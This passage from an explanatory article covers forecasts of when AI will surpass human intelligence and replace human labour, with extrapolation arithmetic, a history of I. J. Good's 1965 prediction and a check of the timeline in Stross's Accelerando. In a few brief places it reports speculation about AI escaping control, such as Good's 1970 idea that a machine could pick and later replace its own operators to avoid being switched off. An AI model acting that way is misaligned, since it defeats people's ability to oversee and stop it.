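# Predictions of when AI will surpass human intelligence and make human labour obsolete

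## What is being predicted, and how a date is derived

Predictions of when artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence give a date when machines will think at least as well as people. Mathematicians, roboticists, novelists and professional forecasters have made such predictions since the 1960s, with dates ranging from before 2000 to after 2100. Many of the predictions also include the claim that nobody will pay for human work once machines can outthink people. That claim needs separate evidence, because machines could be more intelligent than accountants for a long time before any accountant lost a job to one.

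Much of the spread in predicted dates comes from people predicting different events. "AI surpasses humans" can mean that machines match people at most intellectual work, far exceed the best human minds, or do every task more cheaply than a human worker. It can also mean that employers replace their workers. Any two of these events may be years or decades apart.

### Four events

The lowest bar is *human-level AI*, which can do the intellectual work humans do about as well as they can. The more common name today is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used that term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. It has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In early 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra,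 who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed with a claim that the model Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition, because it still could not do a number of useful things people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers see clearly from the valley but whose edge they lose once they walk into the haze.

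In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an *ultraintelligent machine*, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Later writers mostly say *superintelligence*. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three levels, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. People care about AI++ largely because of Good's suggestion that machines able to design machines would set off an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which each generation designs a better one. The *singularity* is a looser idea. On some accounts, it is the point beyond which machine-driven change is too fast or too strange to extrapolate. Muehlhauser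 and Salamon (2012) treat the two terms as synonyms, though someone could expect change that strange without expecting the feedback loop.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) included cost in the definitions they used to survey AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked separately about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation on those terms. A machine that did a surgeon's work perfectly at ten times the surgeon's salary would not count. Other researchers use HLMI for weaker standards, which makes it easy to compare unlike forecasts by mistake. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically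 relevant tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a definition that covers most professions and compares machines with a typical human.

All of these definitions could be met without anyone losing a job. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but job losses depend on adoption, which is affected by what the law allows, whether customers insist on a person, how fast firms reorganise, and what wages workers will accept.

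A forecaster might expect AI to match people at most desk work in 2031, outthink everyone by 2035, do every job more cheaply by 2048, and leave most adults without paid work in 2070, if ever. These dates are consistent. She may think that robots lag behind software, which delays any milestone that includes physical work such as plumbing, and that hospitals and courts change slowly even when a better machine is on sale. A headline writer could still quote her as predicting either 2031 or 2070.

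The choice of milestone matters a lot even within one industry. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how far output would fall if every human stopped working in a given sector. In farming it would fall by 100%, despite all the machinery. She defines *adequacy* as the point when machines on their own can produce anything at all, *parity* as the point when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* as the point when output would rise if the people left. For AI research she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more. Her forecast for when "AI automates AI research" could therefore be two years or five, depending on the milestone. She warns that when a forecast is only a few years out, changing the definition can easily double or triple the predicted time.

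### Where the dates come from

Forecasters derive a date by judgement or by extending a trend in AI's inputs or outputs. Many combine these methods.

Judgement means that somebody weighs the arguments and names a year, or that a survey or panel pools many people's years. This method assumes that these people know enough to answer the question. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not, since their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Pooling cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that everyone shares, and a change in the wording of a question can move a whole group's answer by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, though its members build extrapolation models, which may bias them towards this view. They also adjust their models' results by intuition.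 In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland moves his model's median for one milestone from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he has not found and for possible shortages of data.

Forecasters most often use computing power as the input, because it has grown for decades and is easy to count. Older forecasts measure it in *MIPS*, millions of instructions per second. Newer ones use *FLOP* and FLOP/s. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, about twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP.

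To derive a date for human-level AI from a curve of computing power, a forecaster also has to assume a threshold, the amount of computation that would be enough. The threshold usually comes from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. If that threshold is wrong, or if AI was held back by something other than computation, the predicted date can be wrong even when the forecast of computing power is accurate for thirty years.

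Some forecasts extrapolate what AI achieves, as measured by test scores, revenue, or the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This method doesn't require guesses about the brain, but it does require a measure that tracks progress toward the predicted outcome, and whether any existing measure does so is disputed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs. It criticizes even GDPval, which OpenAI assembled from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts.

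An output trend needs a threshold too. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* dates the arrival of AI that outperforms human programmers by estimating what time horizon and reliability such a system would need, and then when the trend will reach that level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI 2027, is very unsure of the threshold. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years.

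The project puts the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But here too, nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI, and growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

### The arithmetic of an extrapolation

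A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant *doubling time*, the time it takes to double. The wait until it reaches a threshold is then

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ today's level)

where the logarithm simply counts the doublings still to go.

Take some invented numbers. AI today completes tasks that take a skilled person one hour, the doubling time is six months, and the forecaster decides that human-level AI requires tasks of 1,024 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work. Ten doublings turn 1 into 1,024, so the wait is five years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

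| Threshold | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 hours | 6 months | 10 | 5 years |
| 2,048 hours | 6 months | 11 | 5.5 years |
| 10,240 hours | 6 months | 13.3 | 6.7 years |
| 1,024 hours | 12 months | 10 | 10 years |
| 1,024 hours | 3 months | 10 | 2.5 years |

Doubling the threshold delays the predicted date by six months, while doubling the doubling time delays it by five years. The same proportional change therefore moves the date far more when applied to the doubling time, and the difference grows as the threshold gets further away.

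The threshold can still matter as much as the doubling time, because people can disagree about it by a factor of a thousand or more, as Kokotajlo's question about one month or a hundred years suggests. People can measure the doubling time, and they tend to disagree about it by only a factor of two or so. In the example, raising the threshold 1,024-fold adds ten doublings, or five years, as much as making the doubling time twice as long.

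Both effects show up in real forecasts. Kokotajlo reports that his model reaches the *automated coder*, AI that can take over an AI company's coding work, in 2034 if time horizons grow at a constant exponential rate. If he changes only the doubling time, to the faster rate of about four months that fits recent models, the date becomes 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that in 2026 he also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That is a reduction of about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, the simple formula brings the date forward by a little over six months.

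The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but shortages of chips, energy or investment could lengthen it, and AI that speeds up AI research could shorten it.

### Reading a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold and the doubling time gets a range of dates, each with a probability. The range usually stretches further towards late dates than early ones, because the event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed by any amount. In the table, halving the doubling time brings the date forward by two and a half years, while doubling it delays the date by five. Lifland's forecast for the automated coder has this shape, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

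The *median* of such a distribution is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened, not a prediction that it happens that year. The *mode* is the single most likely year, and it comes earlier than the median when the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Ord uses the example of Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, his 10% date is 2027 and his 90% date is some time after 2050. Divided by American presidential term, the distribution gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later, a spread that no single year conveys. Ord's own median, for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific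 progress, is 2038, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

Readers often confuse these numbers. Ord remarks that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". After the AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the group's old most-likely year with a date from the new model's median settings and reported the difference as a delay. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

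A group's "median" can also be ambiguous, because it may mean the middle person's answer or the 50% point of a pooled distribution. In 2023, three forecasters gave median estimates of how long it would take until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. *AI Timelines* lists Kokotajlo at 4 years, Cotra at 13 and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI at 40. The middle answer is 13 and the average is 19. Grace and colleagues instead pool distributions. They take three points from each respondent (for instance, the years by which the respondent gives the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance), fit a smooth curve through them, and average the curves across all respondents. The group's median is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may not be a year that any respondent would have named.

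Some forecasts are also *conditional*, meaning that they apply only if some assumption holds. Grace and colleagues asked respondents when HLMI would arrive, assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption". Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a war or a ban that would stop the work. Her unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and her unconditional median is later than 2045. If a war or a ban does stop the work, that doesn't show her conditional forecast was wrong, because its condition was not met.

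When a predicted date passes without the event, the miss is usually weaker evidence against the forecast than headlines suggest. Suppose one method gave a 50% chance of the event by a certain year, another gave 10%, and an observer trusted the two equally. If the year passes without the event, trust in the first method should fall from 50% to about 36%, because it gave that outcome a probability of 50% and the other gave it 90%. If the first method had instead given a 95% chance of the event, trust in it should fall to about 5%. A miss counts more against a method the higher the probability it gave the event, which is a reason to record the whole distribution and not only the year.

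A string of misses is stronger evidence than a single miss, but weaker than multiplying the probabilities would imply, because forecasts that share a threshold fail together. It also matters which part of the forecast failed. If computing power grew as the forecaster expected but human-level AI did not appear, the threshold was too low, and the growth curve may still be useful. Small misses can be noise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a benchmark on which models scored lower than forecasters had expected, and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of it.

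## I. J. Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine before 2000

I. J. Good broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the two talked there about intelligent machines. In 1965, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

The claim comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper in the yearbook *Advances in Computers* that some bibliographies date to 1966. The paper also contains Good's better-known argument for an intelligence explosion. That argument is about what happens once the first such machine exists, so someone could accept every step and still expect the machine at a different date, or never. Later writers tend to quote the claim and the argument together. *Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the mathematician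 and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes them in a single block, separated by an ellipsis, which makes the date look like a result of the argument.

### The argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so a machine that beat every mathematician but wrote worse novels than a good novelist would not qualify. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition design machines better than any engineer. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again, and Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why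 a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave that condition out.

Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, of an "explosion" that would begin once people used a good enough machine to design a better one. Ten years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in a lecture that automata above some critical size could build automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive.

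The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that building a machine of only ordinary ability would waste money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

David Chalmers restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used his three levels of machine intelligence: AI at least matches an average human, AI+ exceeds every human, and AI++ far exceeds every human.

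1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his version is compatible with almost any forecast date.

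In his famous paragraph, Good argues mostly for premise 3, and in his answer to Bowden he argues for premise 2. Neither argument supports premise 1, which is where a date would have to come from.

Premise 2 depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers says that they need an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children, the usual method that Bowden refers to, reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it to produce a child ten times cleverer. A computer program that gets better with more hardware or more training is much more promising.

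Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than people are, but not how much better the next machine will be. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times better than the first. If the easy improvements run out and the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but the total improvement over the first machine never exceeds about 21%. Good's reasoning is consistent with both cases, though only the first is an intelligence explosion.

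Even the first case might be slow, since forty-nine generations would take 49 years at one year each and almost five centuries at a decade each. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who starts from Good's paragraph, treats it as an open problem how much more intelligence a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. Many people have also questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

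The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more technical objection. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find, whatever method is used. If so, McDermott argued, no method of building AI could be extendible in the way Chalmers needs. Muehlhauser and Salamon reply that an intelligence explosion in their sense only needs a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The program doesn't have to solve every problem of that kind quickly, and its improvement could stop somewhere beyond that point. This seems right, but it answers only the claim that an explosion is impossible. The gains could still shrink too fast for one to happen, as in the example above.

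### Where the date came from

Good reasons most fully about timing in a short chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), written three years before his famous paper. He gives a single year, 1978, and introduces it with the words "For what it is worth, my guess".

Good could point to some progress. Programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Good expected work on AI to expand exponentially for about the next eight years, though he gave no rate.

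He then described how people might build an ultraintelligent machine in stages. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby "at many times the expense", and a further small percentage increase in cost would produce a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

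The progress Good could see in 1962 was mostly on problems he did not consider the main one. He remarks that a small lizard is totally unable to play draughts. But if the hard part is building the equivalent of a lizard, a program that plays draughts is little evidence of how close anyone is to doing so.

In the chapter, Good estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. He used the resulting total of a trillion dendrites to explain why his estimate of the machine's cost was so high. He added that the estimate might be too high, because future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. If one fast component could do the work of a million slow ones in turn, the machine might need only a million components instead of a trillion.

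Good had a rough threshold, but to work out the year it would be reached, he would also have needed to know how much computing power was available in 1962 and how fast it was growing. He used neither figure.

Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, so his 1965 paper also includes a theory of the brain. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that when neurons fire together, the connections between them get stronger. Over time this should produce *cell assemblies*, groups of neurons that excite one another and act as a unit. Good modified this into a theory of *subassemblies*, smaller groups that make up the assemblies, and used it to explain how a brain might physically store memories and meanings.

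Good thought that a machine would need something similar, because meaning lets a brain keep the point of a conversation without storing every word, and this would be just as useful to an ultraintelligent machine. He spends about twenty pages of the paper on this theory of cell assemblies and subassemblies, and about four on ultraintelligent machines and their value.

The theory might be a reason to expect that people could eventually build the machine, but it is a weak reason to expect it by 2000. If building the machine required a better theory of the brain, the date depended on how long that theory would take to develop, and Good had no estimate of that.

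Good had also become a little less optimistic about the hardware. In 1962, he gave the million-fold speed of electronics as a reason why the machine might be cheaper than he had estimated. In 1965, he thought that even with that advantage the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with an enormous number of parts working at once. This fitted his interest in neural networks. In 1960, IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, which learned to recognise simple visual patterns. In a 1996 interview quoted by Barrat, Good said he had thought neural networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

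So the calculations concern the machine's size, speed and cost. The date itself is a judgement by a well-informed person.

### How the date moved

| Written | What Good said about timing | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | No date | – |
| 1962 | A guess of 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | More probable than not within the twentieth century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | "Within a few decades"; later readers report 1993 or 1994 | 23 or 24 |

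Good probably did not become much more cautious between 1962 and 1965, though his two predictions make it look that way. He based the 1965 paper on talks that he began giving in 1962, and he had finished a first draft by April 1963. The predictions also differ in kind, since one is a best guess at the date and the other is a judgement of probability. Someone whose best guess is 1978 should think it more likely than not that the machine will exist by 2000, so Good could have held both views at once.

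By 1970, he does seem to have changed his mind. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and repeats the suggestion that an ultraintelligent machine was a few decades away. If 1993 or 1994 is the right reading of his date, he had moved his estimate 15 or 16 years later in the space of eight years.

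Good still wanted people to prepare. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes his 1970 paper, where he grants that the chance of having the machine soon might be small. Because the consequences would be so enormous, for good or ill, he proposed starting an association to consider them, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. This position is reasonable whether or not his date was right.

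### Work after the machine

As early as 1959, Good wrote that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work. He was unsure whether the result would be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and said it would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

In Good's 1962 chapter, scientists are the first to be affected, since they "might have to take a back seat" once machines take on the hardest problems. The machines then design cheap robots, which cause unemployment. Good expected the machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, and thought they would need to, to make up for the problems their own existence had created.

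On this account, mass unemployment comes after ultraintelligence, because designing the robots requires a very intelligent machine. Many later forecasters instead expect machines to take over one occupation after another on the way to human-level intelligence.

Good gave no separate evidence for any of this. He didn't discuss wages, what the robots would cost to run, or whether people would prefer a human nurse, and his only date for unemployment was the date of the machine. Oliver Selfridge, who wrote the next chapter in the same 1962 book, took unemployment more seriously as a practical problem. He argued that being unemployed is harder than most jobs and should be paid accordingly. If the pay were high enough, he thought, people would happily give up half of it for a job.

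### Survival or extinction

Good opens the 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat connects this claim with Good's experience of the Second World War, when computing machines helped defeat a mortal threat, and with the nuclear arms race that followed.

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it at the ceremony. After Good's death in 2009, his long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton found a copy among his papers and gave it to Barrat. In it, Good recalls his opening sentence about survival and writes that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

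Barrat presents this as a U-turn and concludes that he and Good both believed the intelligence explosion would end badly, but Good wrote only that he suspected it. The change was also smaller than the 1965 paper alone suggests. By 1998 Good had revised how likely he thought a bad outcome was, but he had already raised the possibility of extermination in 1959. In 1970 he warned that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In the same paper, he considered a future in which people became "redundant and ultimately extinct" and the machines carried on without them.

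Good seems to have continued to believe that the machine was possible. In his 1998 note, written two years before his original forecast ran out, he assumed that the machines were coming.

### Turing, Simon and Minsky

Good's date was not unusual for its time. Turing had said in 1951 that once machine thinking started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he didn't say when. His one well-known date, in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, is for something much easier. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with storage for about a billion binary digits would be able to imitate a person in typed conversation well enough that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly.

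A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about as much memory as an ordinary home computer had by 2000, so Turing was right about the hardware. But no program of that year could hold the conversation he thought that hardware would be enough for.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years, or by 1985, machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, or by some time in the 1990s.

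Simon, Good and Minsky predicted different things. Simon's machine has to lay bricks as well as do accounts, but it only has to match people, while Good's has to far surpass them at every kind of thinking. Minsky's standard is vague enough that people could argue about whether it had been met.

All three predictions from the 1960s failed, but they shouldn't count as three independent failures. The three forecasters knew the same small field and had seen the same early programs. In his 1962 notes, Good recommended Minsky's survey of that work as excellent. If early success with draughts and theorems misled one of them about how hard the rest would be, it probably misled the others too.

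People also tend to remember the predictions that gave a date. Good says that when Turing's paper came out, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible at all. Those scientists don't appear in lists of wrong dates because they never gave one.

### What the missed date counts against

As of October 2026, nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's forecast was wrong. He had said only that it was more likely than not, so the miss counts mildly against him. His 1978 guess looks worse because it was off by decades, though he qualified it with "for what it is worth".

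Good's estimate that hardware would have a million-fold speed advantage over neurons was about right, so his reasoning went wrong elsewhere. Around 2000, commercial processors reached a billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second.

Good was also roughly right about the method. In 1962 he thought that ordinary programming might not be enough, and that the answer might be a brain-like parallel network. People would train it much as they train a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. Developers now build the leading AI systems from large neural networks, which they train first on examples and then partly by reinforcement. They did this without the theory of the brain that Good had thought necessary.

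Good also described what might happen if he was wrong. If machines turned out to have a ceiling, he wrote, people would have to make do with ones that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. These would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. This fairly describes the chatbots of the early 2020s. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

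Good had no way to say how long all this would take, because he had no estimate of how much computation it takes to train such a network or when people would be able to afford it. Most later forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive try to supply those numbers.

Good's missed date is almost no evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. He argued that an explosion would follow if an ultraintelligent machine were built. No such machine has been built, so events could not have confirmed or refuted his argument, and its survival for sixty years is not evidence for it.

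Evidence against Good's intelligence explosion would have to come from machines that are good at designing machines. If AI systems became better than the best human researchers at AI research, and progress then continued at its old pace or slowed down, that would be strong evidence that the gains shrink too quickly for an explosion. People can test this before a machine meets Good's definition, because if he was right, AI that does only part of the research should already speed it up somewhat, and that effect can be measured.

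## Charles Stross: the timeline in Accelerando and his rejection of it

In his novel *Accelerando*, the British science fiction writer Charles Stross gave the kind of numbers that Good had left out. Its timeline runs from the 2010s to a singularity, with figures for the world's computing power along the way. Stross does not endorse the timeline as a forecast, and in 2011 he published an essay on why he thinks a singularity is unlikely.

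Stross (2005) wrote *Accelerando* as nine linked stories, which *Asimov's Science Fiction* magazine published between June 2001 and December 2004. The book followed in July 2005. He has since complained about rich technologists who mistake dystopian novels for a road map. Stross wrote that science fiction authors are "not futurists, we're entertainers" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison posted in November 2023.

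### The timeline

Stross breaks up the plot with short news bulletins about the state of the solar system. In chapter 2, 45,000 babies are born each day, and their brains add 10^23 MIPS of processing power. Factories make thirty million microprocessors a day, which add the same amount. In ten months, machines will account for most of the new processing power for the first time. About ten years after that, the solar system will reach a "critical" threshold of 1 MIPS per gram of matter in the planets. The singularity follows, "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless". Stross ends the passage by putting the time remaining at "single-digit years".

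*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the bulletins from later chapters. Together they give this sequence:

| Setting | Computing power in the story |
|---|---|
| Second decade of the century (chapter 2) | New brains and new chips each add about 10^23 MIPS a day |
| Eve of the third decade (chapter 3) | Factories supply most of the planet's thinking power. There are ten microprocessors per person, and the number doubles every fourteen months |
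| Fourth decade (chapter 4) | The total exceeds 1 MIPS per gram. People provide 10^28 MIPS and machines 10^33. The number of processors doubles every 20 million seconds |
| Fifth decade (chapter 5) | About 1,000 MIPS per gram, with little more to come until somebody dismantles the larger planets |

Chapter 2 is set in the 2010s, so eleven more years puts the singularity between the early 2020s and about 2031, which is about now.

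### Checking the arithmetic

The calculations below, which are not Stross's, show that his ten-year step is roughly right given his starting figures, but that one of those figures is very wrong.

In the novel, 45,000 newborn babies represent 10^23 MIPS, or about 2 × 10^18 MIPS per brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Stross knows and cites, estimated that a human brain is equivalent to about 10^8 MIPS, so the novel's figure is some twenty billion times higher. In chapter 4, nearly nine billion people provide 10^28 MIPS, or about 10^18 each, so the higher figure isn't a one-off misprint.

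The chips' processing power is also exaggerated. Thirty million of them supply 10^23 MIPS, or about 3 × 10^15 MIPS each, while a fast desktop processor in 2005 ran at around 10^4 MIPS. Because the two exaggerations are roughly similar in size, the crossover between babies and chips can still happen at a believable time.

The novel's figure of 45,000 births a day is also wrong, but it is too low. The actual number is about 360,000, eight times as many. If everyone lived to eighty, 45,000 births a day would sustain a population of only 1.3 billion.

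The ten-year step is more consistent with the arithmetic. Stross gives the planets a combined mass of 2 × 10^27 kilograms, or 2 × 10^30 grams, so the threshold is 2 × 10^30 MIPS. Suppose that chip factories add 10^23 MIPS a day at the crossover, and that this output doubles every 20 million seconds, or about 7.6 months. At that growth rate, the factories' total output to date equals about 334 days of current production, which is 3.3 × 10^25 MIPS at the crossover. Reaching the threshold requires the total to grow by a factor of 60,000, which takes just under sixteen doublings, or almost exactly ten years.

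The doubling time in this calculation comes from chapter 4, where Stross uses it for the number of processors, not their total capacity. In chapter 3 he says the number of processors doubles every fourteen months. If total capacity doubled at that rate, the step would take seventeen and a half years. But processors also get faster. If their number doubles every fourteen months and their speed every eighteen, a common version of Moore's Law, total capacity doubles about every eight months, and the step again takes a little over ten years.

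Ten months plus about ten years is nearly eleven years, so "single-digit years" does not fit. Chapter 4 contains another slip. Stross describes the machines as ten thousand times more powerful than humanity, but 10^33 is a hundred thousand times 10^28.

The timeline would not hold with a more realistic estimate of the brain's computing power. With Moravec's figure, 45,000 babies a day add only 4.5 × 10^12 MIPS, so chip production would overtake them when it was far smaller. The threshold for the singularity would not change, because it depends on the mass of the planets. Machines would then need 34 more doublings to reach it, and the wait between the crossover and the singularity would grow from ten years to about 32, even at the novel's very fast rate of growth.

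It is also hard to see why 1 MIPS per gram should matter. Most of the mass in the calculation is Jupiter's, which has no bearing on intelligence. If the calculation used only the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10^27 grams, Stross's figure of 10^28 MIPS for humanity would exceed 1 MIPS per gram without any computers. The threshold is a round number that suits a story in which machines eventually turn whole planets into computers.

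The number rests on a more serious assumption that enough hardware brings about superintelligence. Forecasters who extrapolate computing power make the same assumption as Stross. A reader in the LessWrong discussion contrasted this assumption with Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where superintelligence arrives when somebody runs the right program. Another replied that Vinge's program also needs a region of space where very powerful computers can work.

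### Real births against real chips

The crossover in chapter 2 is easier to test than the threshold, because births and chips are both counted. About 360,000 babies are born each day. At 10^14 operations per second per brain, the same as Moravec's figure, they add 3.6 × 10^19 operations per second daily. An estimate of 10^15 per brain makes that total ten times as large.

Nvidia's H100, a chip for training and running AI that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision that AI developers commonly use. This makes the conversion simple:

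| Assumed power of a brain | H100s needed to match a day's births | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations per second | 36,000 | 13 million |
| 10^15 operations per second | 360,000 | 130 million |

Chip companies don't publish daily totals, but by 2025 they were selling AI chips equivalent to several million H100s a year, or roughly tens of thousands a day, and sales have grown since. With the lower brain estimate, the real crossover is therefore either close or recently past. With the higher one, production has to grow about tenfold beyond the lower break-even point, which takes a little over three doublings. Stross counts every microprocessor, including those in phones and laptops, so by his rule the crossover would come somewhat earlier.

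If the brain estimate is right, the crossover would mean that the chips made on a given day can do more arithmetic than the brains born that day. People would still have more computing power in total, because a person lives for about seventy years and an AI chip might stay in service for five. If both kept adding the same amount each day, people would have roughly fifteen times as much. Matching all eight billion living brains at the lower estimate would take about 800 million H100s.

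The crossover would also be a poor measure of intelligence. A newborn's brain needs about twenty years of growth and teaching before it can do an adult's job, and a chip does nothing useful without a program. The timing depends partly on the birth rate, which has no connection with AI. If the birth rate halved, the crossover would come one doubling earlier.

The real world is far from the novel's other milestone, 1 MIPS per gram. A hundred million H100s would provide about 10^17 MIPS, one twenty-trillionth of what that requires. At the novel's rate of growth, closing the gap would take another 28 years.

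### How people become obsolete in the novel

Good expected machines to cause unemployment by designing cheap robots. In *Accelerando*, people lose their economic role because companies stop needing them, and this starts well before the singularity.

In chapter 1, the divisions of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal departments. They create and swap subsidiaries so quickly that a company that owes tax no longer exists by the time the demand arrives. In chapter 2, a lawyer asks the hero, Manfred Macx, whether he is a director of a certain company. He isn't. Its president, secretary and chair are all other companies, which own equal shares in it, and Manfred tells the lawyer that "their regulations are written in Python", a programming language.

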